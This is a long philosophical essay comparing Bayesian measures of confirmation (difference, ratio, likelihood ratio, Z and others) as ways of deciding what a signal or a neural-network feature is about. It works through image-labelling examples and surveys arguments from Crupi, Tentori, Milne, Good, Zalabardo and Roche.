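Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, asked what happens when the evidence counts against H. They imagine a Dr Cheap, who conjoins an irrelevant claim to a disconfirmed hypothesis and announces that the evidence counts less heavily against the conjunction. Adding more irrelevant claims would reduce the disconfirmation almost to nothing.

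Dr Cheap's trick works on the difference and likelihood-ratio measures. Suppose 100 of our 1,000 images show cats and the feature fires on 5 of them, so its firing lowers the probability of a cat from 0.10 to 0.05. Suppose 20 of the cat images were taken on a Tuesday and the feature fires on one of those. The difference is −0.05 for "cat" but only −0.01 for "cat photographed on a Tuesday". The likelihood ratio moves from 0.47 to 0.49, slightly closer to the neutral value of 1. The ratio measure gives 0.5 for both descriptions, and in this case that tie makes the trick fail. These cases matter for signals if, like Skyrms, we include in a signal's content the states that it makes less probable.

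Crupi and Tentori want an irrelevant conjunct to reduce support when the evidence is favourable, but not to reduce disconfirmation when it is unfavourable. They prove that none of eight standard measures meets both requirements. The ratio and Mortimer's measure, p(E|H) − p(E), fail when the evidence is favourable. The other six, including the difference, the likelihood ratio and Carnap's measure, fail when it is unfavourable. Z, which is not among the eight, meets both requirements. When a signal lowers a probability, Z equals the ratio minus 1, so a signal that halves the probability of "cat" scores −0.5 for both "cat" and "cat photographed on a Tuesday".

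One could instead accept that irrelevant conjuncts weaken evidence both for and against a hypothesis, and so accept that Dr Cheap can weaken the evidence against a hypothesis by adding one. Crupi and Tentori reply that this conflicts with logicality, the principle that evidence gives a hypothesis the highest possible score if it entails it and the lowest if it refutes it. If E refutes H, it also refutes "H and X", so both should get the lowest score and adding X should not weaken the evidence. This reply will only persuade someone who already accepts logicality.

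### Arguments that no measure validates together

All seven of Fitelson's arguments are valid on the difference measure, so someone who wanted to keep them all could adopt it, though he found no compelling reason to prefer it to the likelihood ratio, which he later came to favour. Brössel showed that adopting the difference measure no longer saves all the arguments once we add two more from the literature.

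One of these, from later work by Fitelson, relies on logicality, which requires that no evidence support a hypothesis better than evidence that entails it. Confirmation theory should meet this requirement if it is to extend deductive logic to uncertain inferences. The other comes from Franz Huber, who argued that following well-supported theories leads us to the most informative of the true ones. His argument relies on continuity, which requires the more informative of two hypotheses, meaning the one with the lower base rate, to score higher as long as its posterior is not too far below the other's.

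Brössel checked nine measures against these principles, Horwich's assumption about the ravens, and the requirement that irrelevant conjuncts weaken support. He also required that irrelevant conjuncts weaken unfavourable evidence, unless it refutes the hypothesis outright. This is the dilution view, so Z fails here where Crupi and Tentori consider it successful. The results for the six measures most relevant here are as follows.

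| Measure | Conjunct weakens support | Conjunct weakens unfavourable evidence | Ravens | Logicality | Continuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ratio | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood ratio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carnap's relevance measure | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Likelihood difference | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Z | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

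Some of the failures depend on what counts as a measure of support. In *Unfolding the grammar of Bayesian confirmation*, Festa and Cevolani (2017) define incremental measures so that the score of a given hypothesis always rises with its posterior. Horwich needed this step for the ravens, and making it part of the definition rules out the likelihood difference. Festa and Cevolani also constructed an incremental measure that violates the weak law of likelihood, a principle Brössel treats as common ground. Under this law, one hypothesis must score higher than another if the evidence is more probable given the first hypothesis than given the second, and less probable given the negation of the first than given the negation of the second.

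No measure can satisfy both logicality and continuity, so a stricter definition does not help. Suppose a feature fires on 80 of our images and all 80 show dogs. Its firing then makes both "dog" and "animal" certain. Logicality requires the two to tie at the highest possible score, but continuity requires "dog" to score higher, because it is more informative and its posterior is no lower. The likelihood ratio is infinite for both contents, and Z is 1 for both. The difference measure gives "dog" 0.9 and "animal" 0.7, and the ratio measure gives them 10 and 3.3.

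The likelihood ratio and Z also fail to separate some descriptions. When a feature fires only on dogs, both measures give "dog" the same score as any broader description, such as "animal". The ratio measure has a similar problem with narrower descriptions. If a feature fires on every dog, it gives "dog" the same score as any narrower description, such as "dog photographed on a Tuesday". A little luck can put the narrower description ahead on the ratio measure, and a few firings on images without dogs can put the broader one ahead on the likelihood ratio. In a larger set of images with the same base rates, suppose a feature's firing raises the probability of a dog to 0.99 and of an animal to 0.999. The difference measure still favours "dog", by 0.89 to 0.70. But the likelihood ratio is 891 for "dog" and 2,331 for "animal", though their posteriors differ by less than one percentage point.

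Brössel concludes that anyone who wants a single measure has to give up at least one of the four arguments. Choosing the difference measure means giving up only logicality, and choosing the likelihood ratio means giving up only continuity. He also considers dropping the assumption that only one measure is correct, and calls that option very attractive.

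## When the measures must agree and when they can disagree

If several features respond to dogs, the difference, the ratio and the likelihood ratio always agree on which is the best dog detector. They can disagree only about which of several contents belongs to a single feature, and only for certain pairs of contents. Both results follow from the definitions with little more than basic algebra.

### Several signals for one content

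When we compare several signals for one content, the base rate is fixed. The difference measure subtracts it from the posterior, and the ratio measure divides the posterior by it. The likelihood ratio divides the posterior odds by the prior odds, which are also fixed, and odds, p/(1 − p), rise with probability. So all three measures rank the signals by their posteriors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives this result for these three measures and for a fourth, the posterior odds minus the prior odds.

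The measures agree only about the order. Suppose three features raise the probability of a dog from 0.10 to the posteriors below.

| Posterior | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 9.9 | 891 |

The feature that raises the probability to 0.99 scores only slightly higher on the difference and the ratio than the one that raises it to 0.90, but its likelihood ratio is eleven times as high. How much better one detector is than another therefore still depends on the choice of measure.

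The ranking they share may not be useful either. It places the feature that fires on only five images, all of dogs, above the original feature, which fires on 80 images of dogs and 20 other images. Carnap's measure and the likelihood difference both reverse this order. The likelihood difference is 0.78 for the original feature and 0.05 for the five-image feature.

The ratio also equals p(E|H) / p(E), so among features that fire on every dog, the best dog detector is the one that fires least often overall. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi (2010) prove a general version of this result in *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*.

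### Several contents for one signal

The contents we compare for one signal can have different base rates. All three measures rise with the posterior if the base rate is fixed, and fall as the base rate rises if the posterior is fixed between 0 and 1. Crupi and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of an incremental measure.

If content A has a higher posterior than content B, and its base rate is no higher, then A scores higher than B on all three measures. Raising B's posterior to A's raises every score, and then changing B's base rate to A's, which is the same or lower, cannot reduce any score.

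Suppose 200 of our images show grass and the feature fires on 40 of them. Grass then has a base rate of 0.20 and a posterior of 0.40, while dogs have a base rate of 0.10 and a posterior of 0.80. Because "dog" has the lower base rate and the higher posterior, it must score higher than "grass" on every measure. The scores are 0.70 to 0.20 on the difference, 8 to 2 on the ratio and 36 to 2.7 on the likelihood ratio.

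The measures can rank two contents in opposite orders only if the content with the higher posterior also has the higher base rate, so they always agree on the order when the base rates are equal.

A few less familiar measures break the rule. Festa and Cevolani discuss the formula p(H) × [p(H|E) − p(H)], which rises with the posterior but can also rise with the base rate. A content whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50 scores 0.0225, and one whose probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 scores 0.04, although the agreement rule ranks the first one higher. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi earlier used this formula to show that the condition on base rates does not follow from their other conditions.

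### Dogs and other animals

Every image of a dog is also an image of an animal, so "animal" cannot have a lower base rate or a lower posterior than "dog". Usually both are strictly higher, and then the agreement rule does not apply. The same is true of any pair in which one content is a more specific version of the other, such as "dalmatian" and "dog". The rule can also fail to apply to unrelated contents, if one is both rarer than the other and less probable given the signal. But this is normal for nested contents, so most disagreements between the measures are about grain, meaning how specific the content is.

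Whether "animal" scores higher than "dog" depends on how often the feature fires on animals that are not dogs. It fires on 18 of the 200 such images, or 9%. Each measure compares this 9% with a different threshold.

The difference measure adds up over contents that cannot both hold. An image's main subject cannot be both a dog and another animal, so the base rates of these two contents add up to the base rate of "animal". Their posteriors add up in the same way, and so do their difference scores. Other animals have a base rate of 0.20 and a posterior of 0.18, so they score −0.02, and adding this to the 0.70 for dogs gives 0.68 for animals. Broadening a content raises its difference score exactly when the feature's firing rate on the added part is above its overall firing rate. Here the feature fires on 9% of other animals and 10% of all images, so broadening "dog" to "animal" lowers the score.

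The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation reports that any measure meeting three conditions is ordinally equivalent to the difference measure. First, the measure depends only on the joint probabilities of signal and content. Second, it ranks signals for a given content by the content's posterior probability. Third, adding a mutually exclusive alternative to a content raises the score exactly when the signal makes that alternative more probable.

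The ratio measure averages over the kinds within a broad content, whereas the difference measure sums over them. The feature's firing rate on animals is the average of its rates on dogs and on other animals, weighted by the number of images of each. Dividing each rate by the feature's overall rate gives the ratios, which average in the same way. The 100 dogs have a ratio of 8 and the 200 other animals have a ratio of 0.9, so the ratio for animals is (100 × 8 + 200 × 0.9) / 300 = 3.27. An average cannot exceed the highest value in it, so a broad content made up of several separate kinds never scores higher than the highest-scoring kind. "Animal" could score higher than "dog" only if the feature fired on more than 80% of the other animals, 80% being its rate on dogs.

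For one feature, the ratio ranks contents by firing rate alone. *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures* (Crupi, Chater and Tentori, 2012) proves a converse, that a measure is ordinally equivalent to the ratio if it depends only on the joint probabilities, ranks contents by firing rate alone, and ranks signals for one content by that content's posterior probability given each signal. Mortimer's measure, p(E|H) − p(E), also ranks contents by firing rate, but it does not always rank signals by these posteriors.

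For the likelihood ratio, let a be the firing rate on dogs, b the rate on other animals and c the rate on images without animals. "Animal" scores higher than "dog" exactly when

b × p(E) > a × c.

To check this, let x, y and z be the shares of all images that show dogs, other animals and no animal. The likelihood ratio is a(y + z) / (by + cz) for "dog" and (ax + by) / [c(x + y)] for "animal". Cross-multiplying and subtracting the "dog" product from the "animal" product gives y × [b × p(E) − a × c], because x + y + z = 1 and p(E) = ax + by + cz. In our example, b × p(E) is 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009 and a × c is 0.80 × 0.0029 = 0.0023, so "animal" has the higher likelihood ratio.

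We now vary the number of firings on the 200 other animals and keep fixed the 80 firings on dogs and the 2 on images without animals.

| Firings on the 200 other animals | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| 6 to 20 | Dog | Dog | Animal |
| 21 to 159 | Animal | Dog | Animal |
| 160 | Animal | Tie | Animal |
| 161 to 200 | Animal | Animal | Animal |

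All three measures choose "dog" when the feature almost never fires on other animals, and "animal" when it fires on them at a higher rate than on dogs. They disagree when it fires on between 6 and 160 other animals. At six, the likelihood ratio already favours "animal", although the feature fires on 80% of dogs and only 3% of other animals, because 3% is still about ten times the rate on images without animals. The probability ratio also goes wrong, but in the opposite direction. It still favours "dog" when the feature fires on 80% of dogs and 75% of other animals, which makes the feature much more like an animal detector than a dog detector.

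### Adding irrelevant images

The difference measure's threshold is the overall firing rate, which depends even on images without animals. Suppose we add 9,000 such images and the feature fires on none of them. Its overall firing rate falls from 10% to 1%. The 9% rate on other animals is now well above the threshold, so "animal" scores higher than "dog".

| | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
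| Difference, 1,000 images | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Difference, 10,000 images | 0.099 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Ratio, 10,000 images | 100 | 80 | 33 |
| Likelihood ratio, 10,000 images | 111 | 396 | 1,584 |

The posteriors have not changed, because the feature fires on the same 100 images. But the base rates are a tenth of what they were, so subtracting them leaves scores close to the posteriors. Since a broader content never has a lower posterior, the difference measure tends to favour broad contents when a feature fires rarely. The ratio and the likelihood ratio rank the contents in the same order as they did with 1,000 images.

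### The highest possible scores

The difference measure adds up over separate contents, so we can break a score down into contributions from single images. Each of our original 1,000 images has a base rate of 0.001. If the feature fires on an image, the image's posterior is 0.01, so it contributes 0.009. If the feature does not fire, the image's posterior is 0, so it contributes −0.001. The score for "dog" is therefore 80 × 0.009 − 20 × 0.001 = 0.70.

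The content that includes every image on which the feature fires, and no others, has the highest difference score, 100 × 0.009 = 0.90, which equals 1 − p(E). Every other content scores lower because it leaves out a positive contribution or includes a negative one. A search over every possible set of images for the highest difference score would therefore always return "the images on which this feature fires". That is correct, but we learn nothing about the feature from it, so the difference measure is useful only if we choose the candidate contents in some other way.

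The ratio measure gives its highest score, 10 here, to every content on which the feature always fires, including "dalmatian" and any single image on which the feature fires.

The likelihood ratio is infinite for any content that is true of every image the feature fires on, as long as some images lack the content. Suppose 500 of the images show buildings, and the feature fires on none of them. "Not a building" then has a false alarm rate of 0, so its likelihood ratio is infinite. It scores only 0.50 on the difference measure and only 2 on the ratio measure. If the feature also fired on one building, the likelihood ratio for "not a building" would drop to 100, still higher than the 76 for "animal" and the 34 for "dog". Negative descriptions are easy to produce, because most features never fire on most kinds of thing.

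If a candidate content matches the firings exactly, it gets the highest score on all three measures, but only the difference measure rules out a tie with another candidate.

Crupi and colleagues call the highest score that a content could get from any signal its confirmability. Confirmability is 1 − p(H) on the difference measure and 1 / p(H) on the ratio measure, so a common content such as "animal" has a lower maximum score than a rare one on both. "Animal" scores 0.68 on the difference measure and 3.27 on the ratio measure, close to its limits of 0.70 and 3.33. The likelihood ratio has no upper limit, and Z has the same limit for every content.

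### How far the likelihood ratio departs from the ratio

Writing the likelihood ratio as posterior odds divided by prior odds, and rearranging, gives

likelihood ratio = ratio × [1 − p(H)] / [1 − p(H|E)].

The last factor in this formula is 1.1 for "dalmatian", 4.5 for "dog" and 35 for "animal". Multiplying the ratios of 10, 8 and 3.27 by these factors gives the likelihood ratios of 11, 36 and 114. When a content is rare and its posterior is low, the factor is close to 1 and the two measures are nearly equal.

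The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem uses US mortality figures for 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of that year died during it, including about 1.36 million of the 16.6 million who were 75 or older. Learning that a randomly chosen American was at least 75 raises the probability that they died that year from 0.009 to 0.082. The ratio of the new probability to the old is about 9.4, and the likelihood ratio is about 10.1.

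At low probabilities, the likelihood ratio behaves much like the ratio of posterior to prior, which tends to favour specific contents, so it does not always favour the broader content. The two measures diverge only as the posterior approaches 1. The table compares signals that each raise a probability by 0.10.

| Change in probability | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
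| 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.10 | 11 | 12.2 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 12.2 |

The likelihood ratio gives a fixed increase in probability the most weight when the probability is near 0 or 1. The ratio measure gives it the most weight near 0, and the difference measure gives it the same weight everywhere.

Crupi and colleagues compare the difference and the ratio to the two sides of a seventeenth-century dispute about a horse worth 100 crowns, which one person had valued at 10 crowns and another at 1,000. Tolomeo Nozzolini, a priest, thought the higher estimate was worse because it was wrong by 900 crowns and the other by only 90. Galileo thought the two were equally bad because each was wrong by a factor of ten. Probabilities, unlike prices, have an upper limit, so a measure can also take account of how close a signal comes to making a hypothesis certain.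 Z does this, and so does the likelihood ratio, which divides by 1 − p(H|E).

### Contents with equal firing rates

The ratio measure gives two contents the same score whenever the feature fires equally often on each, as with the dogs and otters earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this case is the main point of dispute between the ratio and difference measures, because the difference measure gives more support to the more probable hypothesis.

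As Roche (2014) explains in *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties*, the difference measure equals p(H) × (Q − 1), where p(H) is the content's base rate and Q is the firing rate for that content divided by the overall firing rate. If Q is above 1 and stays fixed, the score rises in proportion to the base rate. The likelihood ratio and Z also rise with the base rate in these cases. Confirmation theorists call this extra gain for more common contents a Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

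Other measures favour rarer contents. One is what Festa and Cevolani call the normalised difference, 1/p(H) − 1/p(H|E), which measures how far the signal reduces a content's improbability. Suppose a feature fires on a tenth of all images, including half of those with birds and half of those with trees. Its firing makes birds and trees each five times as probable, so the normalised difference is larger for whichever is rarer.

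| | Bird | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Posterior | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Difference | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 11 |
| Normalised difference | 20 | 6.7 |

The normalised difference favours the rarer content so strongly that it would be a poor way to label features. In the original example, it scores "dalmatian" at 90 and the single image of a dalmatian in snow at 900.

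When a signal makes contents less probable, the Matthew effect also works in reverse on the difference measure, because a common content has more probability to lose. Roche points out an exception for the likelihood ratio, which is 0 for any content the signal rules out completely, whether that content was common or rare. On the difference measure, ruling out a content with a base rate of 0.30 still counts for more than ruling out one with a base rate of 0.01.

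### Balancing the data

Researchers often test a detector on a balanced dataset, in which half the examples have the concept and half do not. Suppose we make one for each of our three contents, "dog", "dalmatian" and "animal". In the "dog" dataset, for example, half the images show dogs and the other half are a random sample of the images without dogs. We assume that the sampling leaves every firing rate and false alarm rate unchanged.

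Each content now has a base rate of 0.5, so its prior odds are 1. Since the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, they must now equal the likelihood ratio itself. Writing L for the likelihood ratio, the measures become

posterior = L / (L + 1)

difference = L / (L + 1) − 1/2

ratio = 2L / (L + 1).

On balanced data, the difference and the ratio both rise with the likelihood ratio L, so all three measures rank contents in the same order.

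| Balanced data | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 36 | 114 |
| Posterior | 0.917 | 0.973 | 0.991 |
| Difference | 0.417 | 0.473 | 0.491 |
| Ratio | 1.83 | 1.95 | 1.98 |

On the original data, "dog" had the highest difference and "dalmatian" the highest ratio, but on the balanced data "animal" has the highest value on both, even though the feature responds to each kind of image exactly as before. A researcher who balances the data this way has in effect chosen the likelihood ratio, whichever of the three measures they report.

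If every content has the same base rate, whether or not it is one half, the agreement rule applies to every pair and all three measures rank contents by their posteriors. A single dataset cannot achieve this for nested contents, because "dog" and "animal" have equal base rates only if every animal in the dataset is a dog. Balancing therefore needs a separate dataset for each content, so the posteriors we compare come from different collections of images.

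The result also depends on which images serve as negative examples. For "dalmatian", a random sample of the images without dalmatians will include some poodles and other dogs, and the feature fires on most of these. If we instead take the negative examples for all three contents from the 700 images without animals, each content has a false alarm rate of 2/700, and the likelihood ratios become 350 for "dalmatian", 280 for "dog" and 114 for "animal". Dividing every firing rate by the same number doesn't change their order, so the ranking now matches the ratio measure's ranking on the original data.

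Reporting accuracy would also put "dalmatian" first, even with the original kind of negative examples. Suppose we treat each firing as a guess that the content is present, and each failure to fire as a guess that it is absent. On balanced data, the share of correct guesses is the average of the firing rate and 1 minus the false alarm rate, or

accuracy = 1/2 + [p(E|H) − p(E|not-H)] / 2.

The part in square brackets is Nozick's likelihood difference, so ranking contents by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by that measure. Accuracy is 95% for "dalmatian", 89% for "dog" and 66% for "animal". The posterior, which machine-learning researchers call precision, gives the opposite order on the same balanced data.

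## Arguments that one measure is correct

Several philosophers have argued that one measure of probability raising is correct. They usually list requirements for any good measure and then prove that only one measure meets them all. They chose these requirements with either evidence and hypotheses or causes and effects in mind, so a requirement that is reasonable there may still be a bad guide to what a signal is about.

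### The logarithm of the ratio

The philosopher Peter Milne announced his conclusion in a title. Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, argues for the logarithm of the ratio measure, which is PMI. He gives five requirements:

1. The score is positive if the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, negative if it lowers it, and zero if it makes no difference.
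2. The score depends only on the probabilities of the evidence, the hypothesis and their logical combinations.
3. If two pieces of evidence are equally probable overall, the one that the hypothesis makes more probable supports it at least as much. If the hypothesis makes them equally probable, the one that is less probable overall supports it at least as much.
4. Scores for evidence that arrives in steps combine in an orderly way. If the evidence as a whole makes no difference, for example, the scores for the steps cancel out.
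5. If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence supports them equally.

Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, points out that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets the first four of Milne's five requirements but not the fifth. He then restates the requirements, replacing p(E), the overall probability of the evidence, with p(E|not-H), the false alarm rate. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only measure that meets the restated list. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to compare p(E|H) with p(E) or with p(E|not-H). Huber suggests reading such proofs as descriptions of what each measure focuses on, which leave open what we ought to focus on.

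Milne defends the fifth requirement as a weak consequence of the likelihood principle. According to this principle, we can compare how evidence bears on two hypotheses by knowing only how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. The principle is most plausible when the hypotheses are rivals, such as two theories that cannot both be true. "Dog" and "dalmatian" are not rivals, since every dalmatian is a dog, and choosing between them is a matter of how specific the content should be.

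If contents that make the signal more probable score higher, a more specific content will nearly always score better. Our feature fires on 80% of dogs but on 100% of dalmatians, so "dalmatian" beats "dog". Under the fifth requirement, any narrower group of dalmatians then ties with "dalmatian", even a single image. A scientist can dismiss an absurdly specific hypothesis because it was improbable to begin with, but this requirement prevents the score from taking that into account.

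Scarantino also prefers PMI, because he wants a measure that fits both Shannon's theory of communication and Bayesian confirmation theory. PMI fits Shannon's theory because mutual information is an average of PMIs. It fits confirmation theory because it is positive when a signal raises the probability of a state, zero when the signal leaves it unchanged, and negative when the signal lowers it. He concludes "provisionally" that PMI is a suitable measure of the information a signal adds.

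The difference and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio are also positive, zero or negative in the right cases, so they fit confirmation theory in this sense, but they don't fit Shannon's theory. In the image example, there are 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether an image shows a dog. If we average the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the same four combinations that we used for mutual information, we get 2.28 bits, which is more uncertainty than there is for the feature to remove.

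But PMI is not the only quantity that averages to mutual information. Dretske's formula, the surprisal of a state minus the uncertainty that remains after the signal, does too. Average surprisal is the uncertainty before the signal, so subtracting the average uncertainty after it gives the average reduction in uncertainty, which is mutual information. Scarantino rejects Dretske's formula because it doesn't track how the signal changes the probability of each particular state. That is a good reason, but it is an additional premise that doesn't follow from Shannon's theory.

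PMI also inherits a symmetry from Shannon's theory, in which the source carries as much information about the signal as the signal carries about the source. Whether evidence is symmetric in this way is controversial. In an example from Crupi and colleagues, someone draws a card from a standard pack. Learning that the card is a jack proves that it is a face card, but learning that it is a face card leaves a two-in-three chance that it is not a jack. It seems wrong to say that the two claims support each other equally.

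| | Jack, as evidence of a face card | Face card, as evidence of a jack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in probability | 0.23 to 1 | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| Difference | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Ratio | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | Infinite | 6 |
| Z | 1 | 0.28 |

For content, the objection is harder to assess. If calls make eagles more probable, then eagles also make calls more probable, so probability raising is itself symmetric. Anyone who defines information this way already accepts that eagles carry information about calls, and has to explain in some other way why the call is about the eagle. Still, a symmetric score misses a difference between the two directions. A dalmatian raises the probability that our feature fires from 0.10 to 1, while the feature firing raises the probability of a dalmatian only from 0.01 to 0.10. The ratio is 10 in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a content that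 reliably produces the signal from one that the signal reliably indicates.

Milne later concluded that our intuitions about a related matter, how much information one proposition adds to others, involve two incompatible notions (Milne 2012, *Probability as a Measure of Information Added*).

### The likelihood ratio and independent evidence

The statistician I. J. Good argued for the likelihood ratio by assuming that the weight of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. If we toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with the case and add "the coin landed heads" to the evidence, both probabilities halve, but the weight should stay the same. The same holds for an irrelevant event of any probability, so the weight can depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

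The coin supports Good's conclusion less than it seems to, because it leaves the posterior unchanged, and therefore the difference and ratio measures too. If Good had assumed that weight depends on p(E|H) and p(E), the same steps would have led to the ratio measure. The argument depends on the premise that only the firing rate and the false alarm rate matter. Good could not see what else might be relevant, but someone who prefers the difference measure would reply that the base rate is relevant.

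A better argument for leaving out the base rate is that an independent piece of evidence should count for the same amount whether it arrives first or last. Suppose a second feature has the same firing rate on dogs and the same false alarm rate as the original, and the two fire independently both on dogs and on everything else.

| | Original feature fires | Second feature also fires |
| --- | --- | --- |
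| Probability of a dog | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.993 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Ratio | 8 | 1.24 |
| Z | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 36 | 36 |

Only the likelihood ratio gives the two firings equal credit. Combining evidence is central to the computer scientist David Heckerman's work from the 1980s, now online as *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013). Heckerman proposed axioms for changes in belief, as opposed to belief itself, because people who built reasoning systems had used measures of change inconsistently. The likelihood ratio and its rescalings meet these axioms. A companion paper, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), applies the same approach to the scores, from −1 to 1, that the medical program MYCIN used to record how far a finding changed belief in a diagnosis. Some of the paper's axioms are rules for combining several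 findings. Fitelson, in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, found that many measures meet the most basic requirements on independent evidence, so stronger requirements are needed to rule more of them out.

A measure that ignores the base rate is also attractive for signals. When our vervet monkeys moved to a place with a hundred times as many eagles, their calling habits did not change, and the likelihood ratio of a call stayed at 90. The probability of an eagle given a call, divided by the base rate, fell from 83 to 9, and the difference between the two rose from 0.08 to 0.81. If the content of a call depends on the monkeys' habits, it seems right that the score should stay the same when they move. Scarantino would disagree, because on his account information is always relative to background data, which include how common eagles are.

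The argument from independence is weaker when we compare contents, because signals that are independent relative to one content are usually not independent relative to another. It is more realistic to assume that our two features fire independently among images of dogs, among images of other animals, and among images without animals. Each feature fires on 9% of images of other animals but only 0.3% of images without animals. If the original feature fires on an image that doesn't show a dog, the image probably shows another animal, so the second feature is more likely to fire too. Once the original feature has fired, the second feature's firing therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 10 for "dog", instead of 36. For "animal", its likelihood ratio is 234, compared with 114 for the original feature's firing. The two firings no longer have equal likelihood ratios for either content, so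 the likelihood ratio loses the advantage it had in the table.

Fitelson has raised a more technical objection to Milne's proof, which also applies to Good's and Heckerman's. These proofs rely on theorems that need the scores to vary continuously, but any one example, such as an urn of balls or our 1,000 images, provides only a finite number of probabilities. Huber replies that a measure should apply in the same way to every possible assignment of probabilities, and there are infinitely many of those even for one hypothesis and one piece of evidence. He grants that whether the scores must fill a continuous range is a separate question.

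Vassend, who objected to treating rescaled measures as equivalent, has also argued for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. His argument starts from the way we talk about differences in support. On an interval scale such as Celsius, differences can be compared, so the difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same size as the difference between 20°C and 30°C. Vassend argues that a measure must meet strict requirements if we want to compare differences in support this way, and that only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets them. This makes it the only candidate for an interval scale, but he does not claim to have shown that it is one.

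We don't need an interval scale to decide which label scores highest, so this argument bears only on how much better one label is than another. On the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, "dalmatian" scores 3.5, "dog" 5.2 and "animal" 6.8. If this is an interval scale, "animal" is better than "dog" by about as much as "dog" is better than "dalmatian". These similar gaps won't persuade someone who thinks "dog" is the best label.

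### Zalabardo's test cases

José Zalabardo argued for the likelihood ratio in 2009 by using examples to rule out three other measures. Roche sets out this argument and replies to it in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*.

The example against the difference measure comes from George Schlesinger. Finding a flaw in a type of aircraft raises the probability of a crash on a given flight from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Bad weather raises the probability of dying on a military glider mission from 26% to 27%. The flaw seems to support the hypothesis of a crash far more strongly than the weather supports the hypothesis of a death, but the probability rises by about 0.01 in both cases.

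Roche changes the glider example so that the risk of death rises from 1% to 99%, which makes the glider evidence seem much stronger than the aircraft evidence. The difference measure gives the same ranking, with 0.98 for the glider and 0.01 for the aircraft. The ratio measure is higher for the aircraft, at ten million compared with 99 for the glider. The likelihood ratio is also higher for the aircraft, at about ten million compared with 9,801. The original example and Roche's version each count against some measure, so neither settles which measure is correct.

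Zalabardo uses false positives to argue against the ratio measure. Suppose wheezing is as common among people with asthma as weight loss is among people with lung cancer, but rarer among people without asthma than weight loss is among people without lung cancer. Zalabardo thinks wheezing must then be better evidence of asthma than weight loss is of lung cancer. The likelihood ratio always gives this result, but the ratio measure sometimes does not.

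Roche replies with a case in which the hypothesis with fewer false positives was already 99% probable. The evidence makes it almost certain, with a likelihood ratio of 200,000. Different evidence raises another hypothesis from 5% to near certainty, with a likelihood ratio of 100,000. It is at least plausible that the second hypothesis gained more. (Zalabardo eliminated the likelihood difference, the remaining measure, because it can give a hypothesis a lower score for evidence that makes it more probable.)

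David Glass and Mark McCartney tried to repair the argument by applying the rule about false positives only when hypotheses are compared on the same evidence, as they are when we ask what a single signal is about. If the evidence is equally probable given each of two hypotheses, the one with fewer false positives should score higher. Roche notes in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* that the likelihood ratio produces a tie if the evidence rules out both hypotheses, but this small exception is easy to fix.

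The revised rule is a good one for content, and it breaks the tie between dogs and otters in favour of dogs. But the difference measure also satisfies it whenever the signal raises the probabilities. With the firing rate fixed, the content with fewer false alarms must have the higher base rate, and so the larger difference. Schlesinger's aircraft example is the only reason to prefer another measure that satisfies the rule in these cases over the difference measure, and it compares two signals with different contents.

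However, one can adapt that example to a single signal. Suppose a cockpit warning light comes on in one flight in ten million, including every flight that is about to crash, and so raises the probability of a crash from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Suppose it also comes on slightly more often in a westerly wind, and so raises the probability of a westerly wind from 0.26 to 0.27. The light is surely about crashes, but the difference measure scores the wind very slightly higher. The ratio and the likelihood ratio both score crashes millions of times higher than the wind. This is a serious problem for the difference measure if the candidate contents can include common ones that have little to do with the signal.

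Roche also questions whether the likelihood ratio is a good measure of how much a probability increases. We can measure the increase from the base rate or from the probability of the hypothesis when the evidence is absent, and we can express it in absolute terms or relative to the starting point's distance from certainty. Roche finds that the likelihood ratio is a poor measure of the increase in all four cases. For example, it gives a higher score to an increase from 0.0000004 to 0.01 than to one from 0.01 to 0.99. He leaves open that it might suit some fifth way of measuring the increase, but suggests that it is perhaps best understood as a measure of how well the evidence discriminates between the hypothesis and its negation, as a good medical test discriminates between people with and without a disease.

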